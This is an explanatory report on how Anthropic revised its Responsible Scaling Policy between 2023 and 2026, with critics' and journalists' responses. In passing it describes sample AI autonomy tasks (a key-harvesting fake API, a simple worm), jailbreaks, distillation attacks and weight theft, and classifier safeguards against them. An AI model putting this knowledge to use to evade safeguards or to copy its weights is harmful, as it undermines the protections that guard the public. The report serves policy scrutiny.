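# Revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and how reporters and officials received them

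## What is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and who can change it?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary rulebook in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sets out how it will limit catastrophic risks from those models. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026. Critics argue that several revisions loosened specific promises, including one to stop building more powerful models until the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic says it corrected rules that had turned out to be vague, premature, or useless if only one company followed them.

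The revisions matter outside Anthropic because other developers copied the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first policy of this kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Legislators have built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The RSP remains voluntary, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

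### The if-then rule

The core rule of v1.0 is that stated safeguards must be in place before a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. If they aren't, Anthropic stops training the model or holds back its release. The rule applies only to catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) illustrated with "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" and limited to harm that a model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. It doesn't cover bias or misinformation. Anthropic took the basic design from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the evaluation group now known as METR.

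Anthropic graded the danger of AI systems using AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, the numbered standards for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its main model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but too weakly to matter in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined.

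Each level came with two sets of protections. One guards against people misusing the model through the company's own products, and Anthropic now calls it a Deployment Standard. The other, now called a Security Standard ("containment measures" in v1.0), guards against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop a thief from misusing it. In v1.0 Anthropic judged that an attacker could almost certainly undo such training for under 1% of what the model cost to train. A model's level therefore depends on its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not it refuses to use them.

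Biological weapons are the simplest example. A model is ASL-2 if it can supply facts about them that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model that substantially raises the risk of an attack, compared with search engines and textbooks, needs ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard meant that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. The deployment standard required that world-class experts fail to get catastrophic help out of the model, with its filters running, after trying for many dozens of hours on each topic.

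Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the trigger more precisely as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. The test is how much more attackers with funding, up to a year and no initial specialist expertise could do with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic has called prespecified levels like this "capability thresholds" since v2.0. Each threshold has its own required safeguards. The CBRN threshold requires the ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards, while the first threshold for automated AI research requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that the model's own goals pose no unacceptable risk. Under v2.2, if Anthropic can't show that a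 model is well short of a threshold, it treats the threshold as crossed.

### How the tripwire worked

A rule of this sort is worthless if the company discovers the dangerous ability only after training has finished. So in v1.0 Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had never improved, so it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trip early, with a sixfold buffer between the warning sign and the real danger. A model just under the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the sixfold mark. But no one knew how to measure the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its changelog entry for v2.0, which came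 a year later, that the science couldn't yet support a precise figure.

Only one of the two ASL-3 triggers in v1.0 had a numerical threshold. For autonomy, the policy listed five sample tasks that would each take a competent human expert about two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that collects customers' access keys, and another was to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the trigger if it passed half the tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still developing tests with outside experts, and the threshold depended on the phrase "substantially increase".

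If a test tripped and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they weren't ready, it would pause and investigate. From there v1.0 has several branches:

- If the test proved too strict and the model wasn't near the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the RSP through its normal revision procedure, and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
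- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its CEO, its security chief and others would meet to decide whether to delete them.

The first branch is easy to overlook. Changing the policy was, from the beginning, one of the legitimate ways out of a pause.

### The two promises

Two commitments in v1.0 became central to later disputes, and one of them is the pause. Anthropic wrote that following the ASL scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The word "implies" later became important, but Anthropic also commits more directly in the same document to pause training before a model's capabilities outstrip the security measures in place. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop, and described the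 ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to limit it within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Anthropic later widened this exception to cover rival developers generally.

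The other promise concerned the levels that Anthropic hadn't yet defined. Unlike biosafety levels, which classify germs that already exist, ASL-4 would describe systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic thought any definition written in 2023 would soon be wrong. So it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", then define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. The detailed wording was narrower. It required Anthropic to define ASL-4 capabilities and produce tests for their warning signs before continuing training past the ASL-3 tripwire. Anthropic did offer a guess at ASL-4, which it labeled speculative. The guess included AI becoming the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks.

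The pause depends on the second promise, because a model can only be compared with the next level if that level has been defined. A company that reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 would have no further threshold to trigger a pause.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic has always been free to revise the RSP. The "Update Process" in v1.0 required the board of directors to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said then that it expected most updates to be incremental. Under v2.2, the process begins with a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a step that was not in v1.0. The board then approves the change in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text. The same steps apply in v3.4, the latest version.

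The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves decisions about training and releasing models, and interprets the policy. Where the text of v2.2 is unintentionally ambiguous, the officer's or the CEO's interpretation governs, and the company aims to clear up the ambiguity in the next version. The officer is also one of the two people who propose changes to the policy.

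The Trust is the nearest thing to an outside check. When it announced the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission, and noted that trustees own no Anthropic shares. The Trust is consulted on changes to the RSP but cannot veto them, although a revision in April 2026 gave it the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk assessments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

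No regulator or auditor has a say in the policy's wording. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, and the old version of a rule no longer applies once the board has properly changed it.

In v2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. In v3.4, it promises to share the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can now take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. Neither wording sets a minimum notice period or provides for public comment.

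Anthropic has published nine versions:

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version, with ASL-2 and ASL-3, the pause, and the promise to define ASL-4 |
| v2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Rewrite around capability thresholds and required safeguards, with less prescriptive testing |
| v2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New CBRN threshold, AI research threshold split in two, no more promise to define the next level in advance |
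| v2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 Security Standard, without sophisticated insiders |
| v3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Second full rewrite, without the pause commitment and with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| v3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Reworded AI research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| v3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for the Trust over outside review of Risk Reports |
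| v3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| v3.4 | July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold revised again, and fewer staff guaranteed a fully unredacted Risk Report |

There was no sign of a later version by early December 2026. A Spanish-language blog post from October 2026 describes a new "version 2.2", but Anthropic's history of the policy dates v2.2 to May 2025, so the post is not reliable evidence of a later version.

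### Where a change shows up

Several of these revisions drew complaints that Anthropic had made them quietly. The full text of every version is public, so the complaint is about how Anthropic gives notice of changes. It posts a short summary on its RSP web page, adds an entry to the changelog at the back of the policy document, and, for some versions, publishes a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous text.

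Anthropic's web page and the policy's changelog can differ a good deal in what they disclose. On the web page, Anthropic (2026) presents v2.1 as "minor updates" that clarified the thresholds, and mentions a new general commitment to re-evaluate all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It doesn't mention that this commitment replaced one of the two main promises of 2023. In the changelog printed in v2.2, six weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had "decided not to maintain" the 2023 commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels.

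The changelog also has gaps. Its two-sentence entry for v3.0, the most far-reaching revision, only describes the new text as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement. The changelog omits the switch from publishing "before" to publishing "prior to or on" the effective date. A redline would show that change because it marks every edit, not just those the company considers notable. But after v3.3, Anthropic's version list linked redlines only for v2.2, v3.1, v3.2 and v3.3. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what had changed in v2.1 or either full rewrite had to compare the documents line by line.

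Since v3.0, some of the RSP's substance has moved to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself and which it doesn't treat as binding. The company logs changes to the Roadmap separately, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. Anthropic recorded this goal as complete on October 6, 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, and took it off the Roadmap on October 19, while the RSP stayed at v3.4 throughout.

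## What did the October 2024 rewrite change, and who noticed?

Anthropic replaced the entire text of the RSP on October 15, 2024, thirteen months after v1.0. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company called v2.0 more flexible and nuanced, and said it still would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The new version does contain that commitment, but Anthropic rewrote nearly every rule that defined it, and most of the new rules leave more to the company's judgment.

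### Thresholds

Anthropic removed one of v1.0's two ASL-3 triggers, which covered early signs that a model could copy itself. Under v1.0, a model that passed half of the five sample tasks needed ASL-3 protections. A model that can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours now reaches only a "checkpoint" in v2.0. Anthropic must then run further tests, specify the safeguards for a more advanced threshold, and publish an update on its progress. It also "aims" to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard by then, or to be close, but missing that aim doesn't stop training.

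Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had picked the original trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer thought that abilities at this level needed ASL-3. That may well be right, since even in v1.0 Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the real world, and the worm in its sample task only had to infect machines with passwords like "admin".

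The more advanced threshold covers AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it causes "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, the combined growth in training power from more computing and better methods. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling grew about 35x a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2x from more computing for leading models, 2.8x from better algorithms, and roughly 3x from improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and tools. An observed or projected increase equal to two years of that growth in a single year would cross the threshold. That is 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x.

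*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, raised several doubts about this figure. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so a company has to infer it from noisy benchmarks. By the time anyone observes a 1,000x year, progress is already faster than that, although Anthropic partly addresses this by including projected jumps. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, the other two factors would have to contribute about 290x a year instead of 8.4x. That is some 2.7 years of their normal progress in one year, so "doubling" is a higher bar than it seems. Anthropic has redefined this threshold several times since, and v3.4 sets it at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, rather than one junior researcher.

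The new threshold sits well above the old trigger. Anthropic's speculative sketch of ASL-4 in 2023 included a model whose weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development program. Under the 2024 policy, AI research ability triggered at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic added that it expected to need stronger security, including protection against theft by states, and a convincing argument about the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

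The threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons changed much less. In v1.0 Anthropic asked whether a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, and expected the danger to come first from non-state attackers. In v2.0 it asked whether the model significantly helped people with basic technical backgrounds. Helping a terrorist group that already employs trained biologists might meet the old threshold but not the new one.

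The policy's treatment of cyberattacks changed more. The misuse trigger in v1.0 wasn't limited to particular subjects, and Anthropic named cyber alongside weapons as a domain for which it would define threats and tests. In v2.0, Anthropic moved cyber operations to a list of abilities that "require significant investigation", with no threshold and no required safeguards. It reasoned that by the time models had such abilities, evidence might show that stronger protections weren't needed, for instance because defenders could use the same skills.

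### Testing, and four admissions

Along with v2.0, Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed v1.0. On its policy updates page, it listed four places where it had not followed v1.0 to the letter, and v2.0 also changed the rule in each case.

| Rule in v1.0 | What Anthropic did | Rule in v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months, and after every fourfold rise in effective compute | Finished its latest tests three days late | Full tests after six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold rise |
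| Judge autonomy by five listed tasks, described elsewhere in the policy as placeholders | Used different tasks without amending the policy | No tests written into the policy |
| Test with the best known techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Left some basic techniques out of some tests | Match the effort expected of realistic attackers |
| Aim for tests that trip with a sixfold margin | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish that margin | Informal forecasts of how far a model may improve before the next tests |

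The missing techniques were basic. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N generates many answers and keeps the best. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

It gave practical reasons for most of the changes. Testing every three months had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Specific methods went out of date as research moved on. The most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

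The rewrite also dropped the 1% rule, which had set how much effort testers should assume a thief would make. Under v1.0 a model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring it to that level with further training and tools costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. In v2.0 Anthropic instead asked what a realistic attacker could do with the model, including by stealing its weights or getting around its safety training. Its testers must therefore use versions without that training and at least fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. The new standard is vaguer but not obviously weaker, since a determined group might spend more than 1%, or much less.

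Version 2.0 is stricter than version 1.0 in one respect. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 until a test flagged it. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to make a positive case that the model is far enough below each threshold, and if it can't, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold. To make the case, Anthropic maps the most likely ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, runs tests and explains the results, shows that skilled testers can't get useful help from the model, and forecasts how much further the model might improve before the next round of testing.

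It is less clear whether the new schedule is binding. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model had become notably more capable, and to run the full tests if it had. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* singled out the word "routinely" and argued for a plain commitment to run full tests at least every six months. Its author found six months acceptable for the time being, but worried that a company might later release a much more dangerous model based on tests that an earlier version had passed months before.

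Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay does seem minor. The missing sixfold margin is more serious, since v1.0 relied on it to let training continue safely between tests. Anthropic disclosed that problem only on its updates page. Its announcement gave the late tests and altered tasks as examples and softened the point about techniques to the possibility of "slightly better" performance, but didn't mention the margin.

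The LessWrong post's author didn't accept that the risk of underestimating the models was low. In an earlier evaluation report, Anthropic had said it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" Claude 3's capabilities. But the author thought better techniques probably wouldn't have pushed any model over a threshold in the latest round.

The same author made a harsher accusation about the altered tasks. Anthropic blamed an ambiguity in v1.0, but the author denied that there was one, arguing that the policy defined ASL-3 autonomy as a 50% success rate on the listed tasks, so Anthropic couldn't treat that result as only an early warning. The author later withdrew the accusation and apologised. The text of v1.0 supports both readings. The definition refers to the listed tasks, but in the appendix that lists them, Anthropic called them "examples" and predicted that they would change substantially.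 Anthropic also promised to amend the policy before continuing training if it replaced tests that had proved too strict.

Anthropic could make all four admissions because v1.0 set specific requirements to measure its conduct against. Under v2.0 the late tests would have been on time, Anthropic could have changed the tasks freely, and nobody would have looked for a sixfold margin. Only the weak techniques might still have counted as a lapse, depending on what a realistic attacker would have tried. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. Under v2.0, outsiders would have had fewer specific requirements to check for future lapses.

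### Safeguards

In v1.0, Anthropic described ASL-3 largely as a list of things it would do: keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, share information about newly found weaknesses with other AI companies, and fix dangerous flaws promptly, for example in half the time an attacker would need to exploit them. In v2.0, it described what the protections should achieve. The 30-day minimum became "any necessary retention of logs", and Anthropic had to fix flaws quickly enough that the system as a whole didn't meaningfully help an attacker. It dropped the promise to share weaknesses with other companies.

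Anthropic also loosened its rule for attacks by hired experts. The old test required that world-class specialists, after many dozens of hours on each topic, fail to get information that *significantly* enables catastrophic misuse. The new one requires that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to *consistently* get information that *greatly* increases their ability to do harm. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set a number of hours or a pass mark, saying these depend on how well it monitors users and how fast it can respond. The test now applies only to systems open to the general public. For its own staff and trusted customers, Anthropic relies on access controls and monitoring.

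The old security list included sweeping the premises for intrusions, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and setting decoys to detect attackers. The new standard is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing the weights. It still includes some specifics, such as an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic listed many of the old controls on its updates page, in a description of future ASL-3 plans that it labelled non-binding. The LessWrong post's author praised this, arguing that a company that won't commit to specific measures should at least publish its plans.

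Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers it had to defend against, and called this a clarification. In v1.0 it had promised that states could steal the weights of an ASL-3 model only at significant expense. In v2.0 it kept states that attack widely and indiscriminately on the list but left out state programs that specifically target the company, on the assumption that testing would confirm the model adds little to what a state can already do.

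The October 2024 rewrite (v2.0) dropped v1.0's requirement to monitor for distillation attacks under ASL-2, the standard for then-current models. In these attacks, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers, which gets around the security protecting the weights. Anthropic did so because ASL-2 models hadn't reached dangerous levels of ability, though it said distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". But v2.0 didn't include distillation in the ASL-3 standard either, and it removed the ASL-3 limit on how many requests each set of credentials could make.

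The rewrite kept the pause but narrowed it. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as using a weaker model for some topics or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that wasn't possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any new model at least as capable until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. Anthropic expected the stronger steps to be rare. A commenter in a second LessWrong thread, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, thought the interim measures could keep a model on the market more or less indefinitely, since v2.0 had no provision for what would happen if Anthropic never met the full standard. The commenter called this slightly worse than v1.0, in which Anthropic had at least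 promised a post-mortem and a change of policy.

### Changes without a changelog entry

Anthropic's changelog for v2.0 openly describes most of these changes but omits some, including the downgrading of cyberattacks.

Version 2.0 also drops the promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause." It still requires Anthropic to prepare procedures for a pause and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that one might happen. Because Anthropic depends on outside investors, its ability to afford a pause matters more than its procedures for one.

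A footnote in v2.0 widened the exception for emergencies. In v1.0 the exception had covered only cases like a reckless rogue state, and only in consultation with governments. Under v2.0, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The LessWrong post accepted the basic idea but called the acknowledgment too mild, arguing that a company taking such risks should say how many deaths it expects to cause per year.

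Finally, the rewrite dropped the old deadline for defining ASL-4. In v2.0, Anthropic said it was working on the thresholds and would test any ASL-3 model against the "forthcoming" thresholds before deployment.

### What the rewrite added

The rewrite added several requirements that made Anthropic's decisions easier for outsiders and employees to examine. Anthropic now had to write a Capability Report setting out the evidence that a model was below the thresholds, and a Safeguards Report when it claimed to have met a higher standard. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would use these reports to decide whether to release a model. If they approved, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would see the report and the feedback on it before the release. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries when it released a model, to ask internal teams and outside experts for criticism, and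 to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

Anthropic also committed to a yearly outside review of its procedures and to a channel through which staff could report violations anonymously. Version 1.0 had required that channel only as part of reaching ASL-3. Staff could take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to members of the board, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

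None of the new reviewers has a vote. Anthropic had sent its assessment methods to independent experts and to the government AI Safety Institutes, which test advanced models, and it noted that this did not imply their endorsement. It committed to taking outside test results into account "when available" but did not promise to obtain any.

### What critics said

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, made the broadest objection. It argued that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to "trust us to handle it appropriately". Its main example compared the 50% task score in v1.0 with the AI research threshold in v2.0. It also argued that a policy should become more specific as a company gains experience, and that growing competition would tempt Anthropic to use the new leeway.

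In the thread under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter went through the claim item by item. They wrote that the AI research threshold was much higher than the old trigger, while the weapons threshold was about the same, except perhaps for moderately sophisticated non-state groups. They thought the ASL-3 Deployment Standard was weaker, though not hugely, and the new version didn't seem very meaningful to them. They considered the ASL-3 Security Standard no weaker, though both versions were quite vague. They found the new policy vaguer, but said the old one had never really had the precise definitions that SaferAI credited it with.

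That reply holds up well against the texts. SaferAI's example was the only numerical trigger in v1.0, and it rested on placeholder tasks. The comparison is also uneven, because the new threshold has a number too (the 1,000x) and the old trigger had become the checkpoint. The reply was a little generous on security, since Anthropic had dropped its promise about states. Still, SaferAI's underlying point is sound, because outsiders can see when a company misses a score on a set of tasks, even provisional ones, but not when it fails to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

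The second thread reached much the same conclusion after a correction. A critic wrote that the policy used to depend on tests fixed in advance and now depended on the personal judgment of Kaplan and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Another commenter answered that v1.0 hadn't fully specified any test either, and that under v2.0 the two men could only reject a finding that a model is safe, not overrule a team that finds it dangerous. The critic withdrew both points but kept the main one, that the conditions for acting used to aim at objective results and now came from "some opaque internal process". The critic also suspected that v1.0 had in practice amounted to Anthropic eyeballing the risk, and was disappointed to see this written into policy. The commenter's reading of v2.0 is reasonable, but the policy does give Amodei and Kaplan the "ultimate determination" of whether the evidence is good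 enough.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* was less critical of the policy on safeguards. It accepted that exact protections are hard to work out years ahead, so asking for a convincing case at the time is defensible. But Anthropic says the policy should be "exportable", a model for other companies. The post applied what it called the LeCun test, a test of whether the rules would be good enough if adopted by a company run by someone like Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that the technology poses catastrophic risks. It concluded that they would not, because they rely so heavily on the CEO's good judgment, and it called for strong outside auditors to compensate.

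### What the press reported

Little of this reached the news. Coverage seems to have stayed within the technology and trade press, which presented the update as strengthening the policy. Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* reported the company's statement that it was keeping its core commitment. A newsletter headline, *Anthropic Updates Responsible Scaling Policy to Enhance AI Safety*, and CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to Address AI Risks* (2024) were similarly positive. Digital Media Wire repeated the technology site VentureBeat's description of a "sweeping update" aimed at mitigating risk. ETCentric's *Anthropic Updates ‘Responsible Scaling’ to Minimize AI Risks* (2024) said the policy had "been improved" and quoted a description of the new thresholds as specific "benchmarks", although Anthropic had just dropped the only trigger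 with a pass mark.

Reporters working from the announcement would have had trouble seeing the rewrite any other way, because the announcement opened with the new thresholds and the commitment Anthropic had kept, while the relaxed rules were in the changelog at the back of the policy.

The non-binding plans later caused some confusion. In its report on the next revision, in March 2025, NBC Miami wrote that an earlier version of the policy had said Anthropic would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices. In v1.0, Anthropic had listed sweeps for intrusions as an ASL-3 measure. The closest match for hidden devices is on the October 2024 updates page, where Anthropic listed "Technical Surveillance Countermeasures", or searches for hidden surveillance devices, among its non-binding plans.

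## What was changed in the two months before Claude Opus 4 was released?

Anthropic revised the RSP twice in the spring of 2025. On March 31 it published v2.1, which dropped its promise to write the tests for the next safety level in advance. On May 14 it published v2.2, which shortened the list of people the ASL-3 Security Standard must prevent from stealing a model. On May 22 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

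Anthropic had to fulfill its promise about tests when a model reached ASL-3, and the security standard applied only to models that needed it. Opus 4 was the first model to trigger either rule, and Anthropic had loosened both by the day it was released.

### Why Opus 4 got ASL-3 protections

Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, though it hadn't confirmed that it did. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model, its predecessor Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tested far enough below the CBRN threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside testers reported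 that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before.

In its announcement, Anthropic described the move to ASL-3 as proactive and kept open the option of going back to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. The word "proactive" is a little generous, since Anthropic said it couldn't show that Opus 4 was well short of the threshold, and the policy required ASL-3 protections in that case.

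The protections against misuse centre on Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow band of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Experts had told Anthropic that most of the danger lay in long projects with many exchanges, so a trick that extracts one fact matters much less than a trick that works every time. The classifiers aren't meant to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also checks past conversations with slower tools, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and aims to retrain the classifiers against new ones within days to weeks.

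Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. Any employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up so much space that a low enough limit would make copying them slow, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic called the limit preliminary and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. It had 5.2% of its staff in security and related work, just within the 5–10% that the RSP expects.

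### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and its tests by the time a model in training tripped the ASL-3 tests. On its RSP web page, Anthropic mentioned that v2.1 added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two, but it disclosed only in the changelog that it had dropped the promise.

The redline available in May 2025 compared v2.2 with v2.1, so it couldn't show a change that Anthropic had already made in v2.1. The dropped promise would presumably appear in the redline only as unchanged text in the changelog, which v2.2 reprints.

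The promise had already lapsed with v2.0, which left out the deadline. Anthropic acknowledged this in v2.1 and committed instead to re-evaluating the thresholds with each upgrade of the safeguards.

The replacement is weaker in its timing and its content. Under v2.1, Anthropic upgrades its safeguards and, "in parallel with" that upgrade, adds any thresholds the new safeguards couldn't handle. It then checks that the model falls well short of those thresholds. It must finish that check before releasing the model, whereas the 2023 deadline came during training. The new commitment also covers thresholds but not the tests for them. Anthropic kept one deadline, which requires it to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it.

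Anthropic's stated reason, that thresholds don't come in discrete levels, has some merit. In v2.1, the two thresholds numbered 4 call for different protections, since the one for weapons is expected to need ASL-4 and the one for AI research needs only ASL-3 security. This explains why Anthropic stopped promising to define a level, but it could still have promised to write tests for each threshold separately.

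Anthropic had given a better argument in October 2024, when it stopped writing tests into the policy on the grounds that fixed tests can miss new dangers. That is true, but publishing a test before having the scores also prevents a company from adjusting the test afterwards, which was much of the value of the original promise.

### Who noticed, and how Anthropic answered

The dropped promise drew public criticism on the day Opus 4 came out. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article in Obsolete by the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely, argued that Anthropic was treating a model as ASL-3 while its policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4.

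An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, in which "ASL" came to mean a set of safeguards. That was accurate, but Lovely's complaint was that Anthropic had replaced the policy without drawing attention to what it had dropped. The spokesperson also rejected the idea that Anthropic could update the RSP at any time, citing an approval process that involves the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely answered that Anthropic had designed that process itself. He added that the Trust looked behind schedule on one of its own commitments. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

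Mikhail Samin made the charge more bluntly on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site. He wrote that Anthropic had changed the policy because it was about to miss the deadline and had told almost no one, and he urged people not to work on AI capabilities there. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false. The current RSP did specify ASL-4 thresholds, called CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and the company had tested Opus 4 against both and published the results in the model's system card. Samin withdrew the accusation and apologised. He said he had only glanced at the table of contents and trusted Lovely's reporting, and that he remembered the 2023 promise as being about thresholds, not safeguards.

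Anthropic made the same point to Lovely, who added it to his article after publication. He also added that a redline on Anthropic's site discussed the change, but the version history on the web page didn't flag it. A reader commented that he should also have mentioned the replacement commitment and the changelog entry. Lovely kept his main claim. The 2023 promise covered "warning sign evaluations" as well as thresholds, but the 2025 policy contained only the thresholds.

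The text of v1.0 bears Lovely out, and Samin conceded more than he had to. The quickest way to see what was and wasn't missing is to take ASL-4 apart:

| Part of ASL-4 | Did the 2023 promise cover it? | In the RSP on May 22, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Yes | Defined, as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Tests for warning signs | Yes | Absent, though Anthropic had run its own tests on Opus 4 |
| Safeguards | Only on a loose reading | One line on security (stopping theft by states), with details of both standards left for later |

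Whether the promise covered safeguards depends on which wording one uses, the short or the detailed. The short wording can be read to include them, because Anthropic's definitions of ASL-2 and ASL-3 had included safeguards.

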